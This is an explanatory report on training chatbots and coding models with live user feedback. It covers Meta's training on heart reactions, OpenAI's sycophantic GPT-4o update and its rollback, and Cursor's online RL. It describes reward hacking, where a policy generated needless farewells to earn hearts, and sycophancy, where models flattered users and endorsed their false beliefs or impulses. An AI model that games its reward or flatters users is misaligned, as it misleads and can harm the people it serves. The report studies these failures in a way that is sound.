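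The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased holds only if its estimates of the four groups are correct. Copying records alone can't establish that, because they determine only the product $pq$. A 30% copy rate could mean that 60% of users like a response and half of those copy it, or that everyone likes it and 30% copy it. In the simulations, the researchers could check the estimates against the true labels. With real users, a developer would need outside evidence to separate $p$ from $q$, such as ratings from a random sample of users, collected whether or not they had copied anything.

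## Meta AI: training on heart reactions

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a response to attach an emoji to it. They give a heart to about one message in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, RLUF, that Meta used to train a language model to earn more hearts. Meta then tested the model on the chatbot's users. The experiment covers one round of the loop, with one reward model, three policies and one live test.

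### Why hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, plainly positive or negative, and related to whether people kept using the product. They compared hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down using new users' first-day activity and whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. Their regression controlled for factors including how many prompts a user had sent and how often the user had asked for images. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down.

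An 8% rise in the odds is smaller than an 8-point rise in the probability. If 30% of new users normally stayed, it would raise that share to 31.6%. Ten percentage points is also a very large change for a reaction that appears on 0.1% of messages. And the regression can't tell whether hearts lead people to stay, since someone who likes the chatbot on the first day may both give hearts and come back. It shows that people who give hearts tend to stay, but it doesn't show that a model that receives more hearts will keep more people.

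### Predicting a heart

Hearts are too rare to score every response the policy writes in training, so Han and colleagues trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict them. They started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 3 and replaced its output layer with one that gives a probability. Each training example held up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a label of 1 if the user gave the response a heart and 0 if not.

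Hearts are so rare that a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of hearts to 10% in a set of one million examples. This makes P[Love]'s scores higher than the live rates, so the scores are useful only for comparison with each other.

These labels differ from the paired comparisons used to train most reward models, because each conversation supplies one response and no alternative. The user may also be reacting to something earlier in the chat. To test how much accuracy is lost without pairs, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons, randomly discarded one response from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest. It ranked pairs only 3% less accurately than a model trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 samples. This suggests that the single-response format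 loses little accuracy, but the labels in this test still came from people asked to judge the responses rather than from users reacting with a heart during a chat.

On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] gave a randomly chosen response with a heart a higher score than a randomly chosen one without a heart 85% of the time (an AUC of 0.85). Its scores correlated only weakly with response length (0.10), so padding an answer would do little to raise its score.

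Han and colleagues then compared P[Love] with past A/B test results. They had ten earlier versions of the chat model answer the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the average P[Love] scores with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had recorded in the tests. The correlation was 0.95. They concluded that P[Love] could help to decide which models to release, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. But Meta had not trained any of the ten versions directly to earn hearts, and it is harder to predict the rate of heart reactions for a model trained to raise its P[Love] score.

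### Three rewards on three sets of prompts

The policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already followed instructions. Han and colleagues trained it with a variant of Mixture of Judges, a method for pursuing several goals at once. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta introduced the method in *The Perfect Blend* (2024). They objected to the usual practice of adding several reward scores together with fixed weights. For example, weighting helpfulness at 90% and harmlessness at 10% may suit ordinary questions but still produce dangerous answers to dangerous ones. They instead sorted prompts into tasks and gave each task its own reward model and its own "judges", which are pass-or-fail checks for problems such as a wrong answer to a maths question or a needless refusal. One task already aimed at responses people would like, but paid annotators made those judgments.

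RLUF had three tasks. A helpfulness reward model, trained on annotators' comparisons, scored answers to general and reasoning prompts. A safety reward model scored answers to adversarial prompts. P[Love] scored answers to prompts from live traffic. Each task produces its own update $g$ to the weights, and the updates add up as

$$\Delta\theta \propto 0.7\,g_{\text{helpfulness}} + 0.3\,g_{\text{safety}} + w\,g_{\text{love}}.$$

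Han and colleagues trained a baseline policy with $w = 0$, a "moderate" policy with $w = 0.1$ and an "aggressive" policy with $w = 0.3$. These weights balance updates from different prompts, whereas the weights in the earlier reweighting example balanced two scores for the same response. When the policy answered a prompt from the heart task, no helpfulness score counted.

For each prompt, the policy wrote four responses, and training raised the probability of the one with the highest score. In Xu and colleagues' version, the size of the increase depends on how much that response outscores a reference answer. Before ranking, their method discards responses that have drifted too far from the original model. Han and colleagues also used a KL penalty to limit drift. A run took about 10,000 steps over one to two days on 256 H100 GPUs.

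### More hearts, less help

Meta randomly assigned real users to one of the three policies, and each policy answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Responses that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
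| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The moderate policy received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive one 28% more. The larger gain is 280 extra hearts per million responses, or about one for every 3,600. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 37% for the aggressive policy and from less than 1% to 19% for the moderate one. Both intervals treat every prompt as an independent trial, but Meta randomised users rather than prompts. A few people who give hearts freely could account for many of them, so the true intervals are probably wider. The aggressive policy's gain would probably still be statistically significant after correcting for this, but the moderate policy's might not be.

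Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by about 4% for the moderate policy and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between the scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the aggressive policy's deficit of 0.25 points means a judge would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the moderate policy's deficit of 0.07. The policy that gained more hearts therefore became noticeably but not ruinously less helpful, at least as the helpfulness model measured it.

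Most visibly, responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where they were also common in the training data.

### The farewell hack

The aggressive policy also began generating goodbyes for no reason. Han and colleagues saw this most often when a prompt was unclear or contained no instruction. For example, when one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the policy repeatedly generated good wishes and "Bye!"

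The cause was that users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have a heart. P[Love] took the preceding conversation as input, so in principle it could have learned that a goodbye suits a user who is leaving but not one who is saying hello. But earlier models presumably seldom answered a greeting with a goodbye, which would have left P[Love] with few examples of such replies getting no heart.

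Users' habit of reacting at the end of a conversation also discourages follow-up questions. Both policies trained on hearts ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. A question invites another turn, and if the conversation goes well, the user gives the heart to a later message. Because the reward covers one response at a time, the response that asked the question gets no credit for the later one.

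Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive policy, because they found no repeated goodbyes in the moderate one. Yet the moderate policy answered one user's greeting with "Hello! It was nice chatting with you" and wished them a wonderful day. It also accounts for more than half of the rise in farewells and had already lost as many of its questions. Lowering the weight stopped the repeated goodbyes but left much of the shift that produced them, which a developer checking only for repetition would have missed.

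Farewells also explain very little of the gain in hearts. If the extra farewells earned hearts at twice the average rate, as in the training data, they would have raised the total by about 2%, compared with the full increase of 28%. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone. A developer could therefore remove nearly every needless goodbye and keep most of the hearts.

In the classic experiments on over-optimisation, the reward model's score kept rising while the true score fell, but here both rose. P[Love]'s average score went up by 18% for the moderate policy and 33% for the aggressive one. Live hearts rose somewhat less but were still increasing at the highest weight, so P[Love] still predicted hearts. The aggressive policy would have won an A/B test that counted only hearts, despite its needless goodbyes.

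### Refusals and facts

People rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request, so P[Love] gave low scores to some justified refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter such examples out of its training data with a small safety classifier. This helped only marginally, and they left the data largely unchanged and relied on the safety reward to compensate. The safety reward did not compensate fully, and safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both policies trained on hearts, although the weight on safety had not changed.

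P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Users gave hearts to answers they thought were correct, but they often couldn't tell which answers were. Han and colleagues concluded that P[Love] was likely to be useful only for tone and style.

Training a model's tone may also affect its reliability. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the instructions for making responses warmer required every factual detail to stay the same, but the models still became less reliable and more sycophantic. RLUF's published measures don't include factual accuracy, so it's unclear from them whether the same thing happened to the models Meta trained with it.

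### Reactions and interests

Because Meta assigned users at random, the A/B test is good evidence that the new policies caused people to give more hearts. Some users evidently enjoyed some messages more, which has some value, especially in role-play and companionship, where enjoyment is much of the point. But more hearts don't establish that the policies served people better, and the reported results don't include how many users came back, got what they needed or felt better afterwards.

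The earlier link with retention doesn't fill the gap. If that link is accurate and causal, a rise from 0.100% to 0.128% would increase the odds of a user staying by about 0.02%. At a retention rate of 30%, that is one more returning user in roughly 22,000. Retention is also an imperfect measure of people's interests, since people return to things that are bad for them.

One of the published comparisons shows how users' reactions can diverge from their interests. A user says that their day is going badly. The baseline offers to listen and ends by asking what is on their mind. The reply with the higher P[Love] score drops that question, assures the user that tough times are temporary and introduces a list of resources. Someone who wanted a quick kind word might prefer the second reply, but it doesn't invite someone who wanted to talk to say more. Hearts don't show which kind of reply a user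 needed, and if the user who wanted to talk leaves, the data record only another response without a heart.

The shorter goodbye has some merit, because many closing questions are filler and leaving them out at least avoids prolonging conversations. But nobody chose this behaviour for that reason. It resulted from the habits of the small minority of users who press the heart, and the tone then changed for everyone, including users whose responses were among the 99.9% that get no heart.

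Meta had given extra weight to emotional reactions before. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported from internal documents that from 2017 Facebook's ranking algorithm counted each emoji reaction, including "love" and "angry", as five likes. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the reasoning was that a reaction takes an extra step and so signals a stronger emotional impression. Members of the company's integrity teams raised concerns that this would amplify anger. A heart expresses a kinder feeling than an angry face, but using either in this way assumes that stronger feeling indicates greater value. Facebook used reactions to decide which existing posts people saw, whereas RLUF used hearts to change what the model wrote.

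### Constraints and weaker uses of the signal

Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a fix that rewards hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. Given four candidate replies to a greeting, training would first discard any below a set level of helpfulness, then choose the remaining one with the highest P[Love] score. The first step would remove a needless goodbye but should keep a goodbye to someone who was leaving. Xu and colleagues' method already discards responses that fail a judge before it ranks the others, so it would need little change to do this. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* applies a similar principle to pairs of preferred and rejected responses, maximising one objective while keeping the others above chosen minimums.

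Such a floor catches only the faults that the helpfulness model can detect. It should catch a goodbye in reply to "hello", but it might well miss a false claim in a warm, fluent answer, or a sympathetic reply that leaves out a useful question.

Meta's developers were more cautious with another product, the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. Here the loop did run for many rounds with real users. The developers trained models to predict five user signals, including hearts, but kept only the two that predicted whether the user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. They used these models' scores only to help choose which sampled responses went into each version's fine-tuning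 data. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared responses.

Nie and colleagues judged models that predict user signals unsuitable as direct rewards for RL. As with hearts, users gave thumbs up at the end of a chat, where flattery and good wishes are common, and not to the clarifying questions that came earlier. Nie and colleagues liken the bias toward these closing messages to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. The models' predictions also reflected the user's mood in previous turns instead of the quality of the latest response.

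Another of their experiments may help explain why Meta AI's goodbyes repeated. They hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't favour them, but the policy's average use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 training steps, because the policy was imitating emojis in the earlier turns of its training conversations. A farewell in the conversation history could encourage the next one in the same way. If so, correcting the reward alone would not be enough.

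The failure of version 12 gave Nie and colleagues another reason to keep user signals out of the direct reward. The reward model scored that version's responses above the old ones on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but the win rate was only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, and how regularly people used the product hardly changed. Nie and colleagues now treat a wide gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aim for a win rate of about 60%, with a ceiling of 65%. The next three versions stayed within that limit, and engagement rose again.

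## ChatGPT: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The resulting update was so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. Meta had compared its policies trained on heart reactions with a baseline, so the effect of that reward is fairly clear. OpenAI released its update to everyone, and its two public accounts give the company's own early diagnosis without comparing the model with a version trained without the new signal.

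### Release and rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

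Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI was also worried because the model had been fuelling users' anger and urging them to act on impulse.

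OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it dated only from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted publicly that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". The drift towards sycophancy had therefore started at least one update before the one that OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI didn't restore an even earlier version because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

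### One round with a new reward

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in separate rounds, not continuously from its users' clicks. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, each with a new run of fine-tuning. Engineers tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated that model before release. The training consisted of SFT on example responses, followed by RL with rewards from several sources for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April update was a single round of the loop, about a month after the previous one.

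The update changed how feedback was used, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the old reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.4 points in favour of the flattering one. If the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta = 0.2$, then under the exact solution for KL-penalised training, the model gives the flattering answer 0.7% of the time with the old reward, 5% with any one change and 73% with all three. Testing the changes one at a time would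 therefore reveal little about their combined effect.

It is less certain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams identified a single cause, which was that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI's published account says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It is also unclear how new this use of the ratings was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used them this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first account describes the ratings as one of the usual ways it teaches its models, which suggests at least some earlier use.

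Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later evidence from other models suggests a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) tested 14 models on messages written for synthetic users. The models went along with claims that called for correction or qualification 7 percentage points more often when a matching user profile came just before the message.

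### Why the tests passed it

Results from OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, so a model that praised an ordinary user's bad idea would pass.

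The update did well in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave candidate versions to a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between paired responses and patterns of use. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the responses of the version that OpenAI later released and were more likely to return to it daily.

The only warning came from people who had spent time talking to the model. Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and employees set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, but some thought the model "felt" slightly off. In both accounts, OpenAI chose to go by the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease.

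Those numbers were partly circular. A model rewarded for thumbs up learns to do whatever gets people to press the button, and an A/B test that counts thumbs up measures how well it learned this. The test can still reveal that a reward model mispredicts how users will react, and Meta's live test checked its heart predictor, P[Love], in this way. But if users approve of the wrong things, the reward and the test share the same error. Suppose ratings reflect quality plus a bonus for agreement. A model that loses one point of quality and gains two points of agreement will score better in training and then win the A/B test.

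Return visits are an independent check only if flattery doesn't also bring people back, and the flattering version did better on this measure too. The same doubt applies to the remedy in OpenAI's first account, which was to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A better check would be free of the users' bias, such as a set of false claims with known answers, or a tester who has no stake in being praised.

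### Whether people prefer agreement

How much this circularity matters depends on how strongly approval favours agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023), an early and influential study, used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's crowdworker data for 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The data also rewarded truthfulness.

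Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a truthful one 95% of the time. The truthful answers in that comparison were bare corrections, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me," a detail people often omit when they quote the figure. When the truthful answer explained the user's mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, although the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers showed a similar pattern and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold these beliefs themselves, so the experiment shows how well outsiders can spot a persuasive falsehood, not how people react to being contradicted.

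Later experiments did put people in the user's position. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Participants who talked to a sycophantic version rated its responses 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. They also became 25% more convinced they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In a second experiment, 804 people read answers to hypothetical conflicts. Those who read sycophantic answers again rated them 9% higher in quality, and were 28% less willing to make amends.

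People also choose sycophantic models when they have alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

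*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) suggests that users may dislike being challenged more than they like extra flattery. Naveed and Fain created four personas by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions, and randomly assigned each participant to one of them. In one study, 200 participants discussed contested policies; in the other, 198 got feedback on emails they had written. When the researchers' tests challenged the personas' answers, the "objective" persona, which put accuracy above agreement, was 82% accurate, compared with 60% for the ordinary model and 9% for the most sycophantic persona. Yet participants found the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The two sycophantic personas gained no significant advantage over the ordinary model.

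If that result holds generally, training on approval would push an accurate model towards the usual level of agreement, but agreeing more than that would gain it little approval. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's A/B test, in which users favoured a model that agreed with them much more than usual. Naveed and Fain may have missed a small preference because each study had only about 50 people per persona, whereas a company with hundreds of millions of users can detect one. Users in OpenAI's test may also have favoured the update for its other improvements.

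Evidence from records of people's choices is similarly mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade how much responses in three preference datasets agreed with the user. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Who judged | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
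|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public comparison site | +8.6 points | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and much of the preference for agreement arose when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But in Chatbot Arena, the dataset closest to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because people judge answers to their own questions, the preference for agreement was largest in the cases that matter most, when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. It was also about twice as large for high-stakes claims (16.3 points) as for low-stakes ones (7.8 points).

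### How training amplifies a preference

A slight preference for agreement can have a large effect on the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Take a prompt that contains a false belief and divide the starting model's possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. After KL-penalised training, the model agrees more often than before exactly when

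$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}\right].$$

When the KL penalty is strong (a large $\beta$), this depends on which group has the higher average reward. When it is weak, a few very high scores can determine the result. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3 because it is particularly charming. Corrections have the higher average, 0.5 against 0.3. If the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time, training at $\beta = 10$ lowers that very slightly, but $\beta = 1$ raises it to 43%.

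If the reward stays the same and each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, ten rounds at $\beta = 10$ are equivalent to one at $\beta = 1$. In the example, agreement stays just below its starting level for three rounds, passes it in the fourth and reaches 43% in the tenth. A developer who tested for sycophancy only after the first round would find a small improvement and miss the later increase.

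Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The responses endorsing the error had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common, and choosing from more responses strengthened the effect. On the remaining questions, the same procedure reduced sycophancy. Whether preference training makes a model more sycophantic overall therefore depends on the mixture of prompts.

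Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the response, because that person may share the misconception. They did not test this, but if they are right, feedback from real users is especially prone to the bias.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) dispute that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on successive checkpoints of three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the largest increases came after preference training, during RL on checkable problems, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 93%.

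This is good evidence that one-off fine-tuning also produces sycophantic models, and that removing user feedback would not eliminate sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the preference pairs for OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 contrasted a large model's replies with a tiny model's. Yang and colleagues were therefore mostly not measuring the effect of human approval, let alone the effect of users rating replies to their own messages.

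### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, having released this one without explaining what might change.

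For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). Shapira and colleagues later derived a similar remedy, in which the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example above, at $\beta = 1$, subtracting 0.57 would return agreement to 30%. The difficulty is building a detector that reliably recognises such answers and that the model can't learn to fool.

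On OpenAI's offline test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are relative reductions, so they don't show how common sycophantic responses were before or after. If the grader that supplied the training reward also scored the tests, the same objection applies to these results as to the thumbs ratings in the April A/B test. There is some outside support, however, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a team from Common Sense Media and Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

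OpenAI continued to learn from users with GPT-5, which included a router that decides which model should answer each message. OpenAI trained the router continuously on measured correctness and on user signals, such as when people switched models and which responses they preferred. A bias in those signals would affect which model people got, so it could encourage flattery less directly than rewarding the wording of an answer. For emotionally sensitive conversations, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update launched on 3 October 2025. It reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

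The commercial pressure remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Customers could already choose a friendlier personality.

By 2026, OpenAI had extended its use of blocking tests. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation, covering misaligned behaviour in general, that the model had to pass before staff could use it. According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 report in the Hungarian technology press, OpenAI was putting increasing emphasis on ChatGPT contradicting users when there was good reason to.

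### Users as an alarm

Within days, users also found the fault that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI cites their feedback among the signals that led to the rollback, and argues that real-world use helps it notice subtle changes that no evaluation was designed to catch. A company that updates its model often also has a recent version to restore. These are advantages of a loop, though a developer could get much of the same benefit from a static model by listening to complaints.

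Users exposed the problem by describing a pattern they had noticed and posting examples publicly. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to cause it recorded only quick reactions to single replies. A developer who collected only those ratings and data on return visits would have had good reason to keep the update.

Complaints are also most useful when a change is sudden and obvious. The March version, which OpenAI restored, caused no comparable outcry, although Altman and other leaders had been receiving puzzling emails that month from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases. Some of the people most affected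 by ChatGPT agreeing with them that spring and summer used it for hours every day, which would have looked like success on a measure of daily use.

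## Cursor: code suggestions and a coding agent trained on live use

Cursor releases new checkpoints far more often than Meta or OpenAI did in the cases above. It has trained two kinds of model on the reactions of programmers who use its code editor. Tab suggests code as they type, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole requests by editing files and running commands. Programmers can test a response by running the code, a kind of check that chatbot users often don't have. Nearly everything known about this training comes from Cursor, which has published percentage changes without sample sizes or margins of error.

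### When to suggest nothing

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. It predicts the programmer's next action and may display it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day by September 2025, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain).

Wrong suggestions are distracting, and the code often gives no clue to what the programmer will do next, so a good model must sometimes suggest nothing. GitHub Copilot, an older rival, used a separate filter to decide when to show a suggestion. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that the filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used the policy gradient to train the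 suggestion model itself to avoid producing poor suggestions.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15. One with a 10% chance averages $-0.15$, so the model does better by showing nothing. The model never has to state a probability. To set a different threshold $t$, the developer would reward acceptance with $1-t$ and rejection with $-t$.

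Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for Tab's ability to jump to another part of the code and continue there. The simple version ignores size, so three accepted one-line suggestions would earn 2.25 in total, while a single accepted suggestion containing the same three lines would earn only 0.75.

The policy gradient needs samples from the current model, so Cursor released a new checkpoint to users after each update. Releasing it and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, Tab receives 25 to 33 million in that time, though it shows no suggestion for many of them.

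The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and still accept about 25, while rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the new model differed from the old one in other ways, so some of the change may have had other causes.

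### A reproduction without users

In October 2025, the developers of RLinf, an open-source RL framework, published their own version of Tab's method in *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*. They modified Continue, an open-source coding assistant, to report whether a user accepted each suggestion. The software recorded a rejection if the user made another edit or let ten seconds pass without pressing Tab.

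However, they didn't have enough real users to train on, so they used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to score the completions from 0 to 10. They trained on about 3,000 Python examples and tested on 1,000. The average test score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 4.5 to 6.9. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 6.5 without this training.

The experiment shows that the algorithm can work with a single response per request. Many RL methods for language models compare several responses to the same prompt, but a live editor shows only one suggestion and gets one reaction. RLinf used a form of PPO that doesn't need several responses to compare. The experiment provides little evidence about learning from programmers, because DeepSeek both judged the training examples and scored the test. This makes the result circular in the same way as OpenAI's A/B test.

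### Composer's training before release

Composer does much longer tasks than Tab. It may search a codebase, edit several files, run the tests and correct its own mistakes before it answers. Cursor released the first version on 29 October 2025, after training it with RL in simulated coding environments. According to the announcement, which Willison quoted at the time, the training required running hundreds of thousands of these environments at once. For Composer 1.5, released in February 2026, Cursor scaled up the RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model. Post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model had.

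For Composer 2, a month later, the company also added a stage of continued pretraining. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, and trained it to predict the next token in a large dataset consisting mostly of code. A short phase of SFT on coding tasks followed. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* (Fireworks supplied computing infrastructure), Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said that the model learns about code libraries and common patterns through continued pretraining, but it learns to tell correct code from incorrect code through RL.

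In the RL stage, Composer makes several attempts at each task in a copy of the environment Cursor's users work in, with the same tools. The reward covers correctness, brevity and good engineering practice. Cursor also added rewards for style and communication, and penalties for faults such as leaving items on its own to-do list unfinished. When the model developed unwanted habits during training, the engineers sometimes added another reward to correct them. For example, at one point the model was leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it began using the terminal for everything instead of its other tools.

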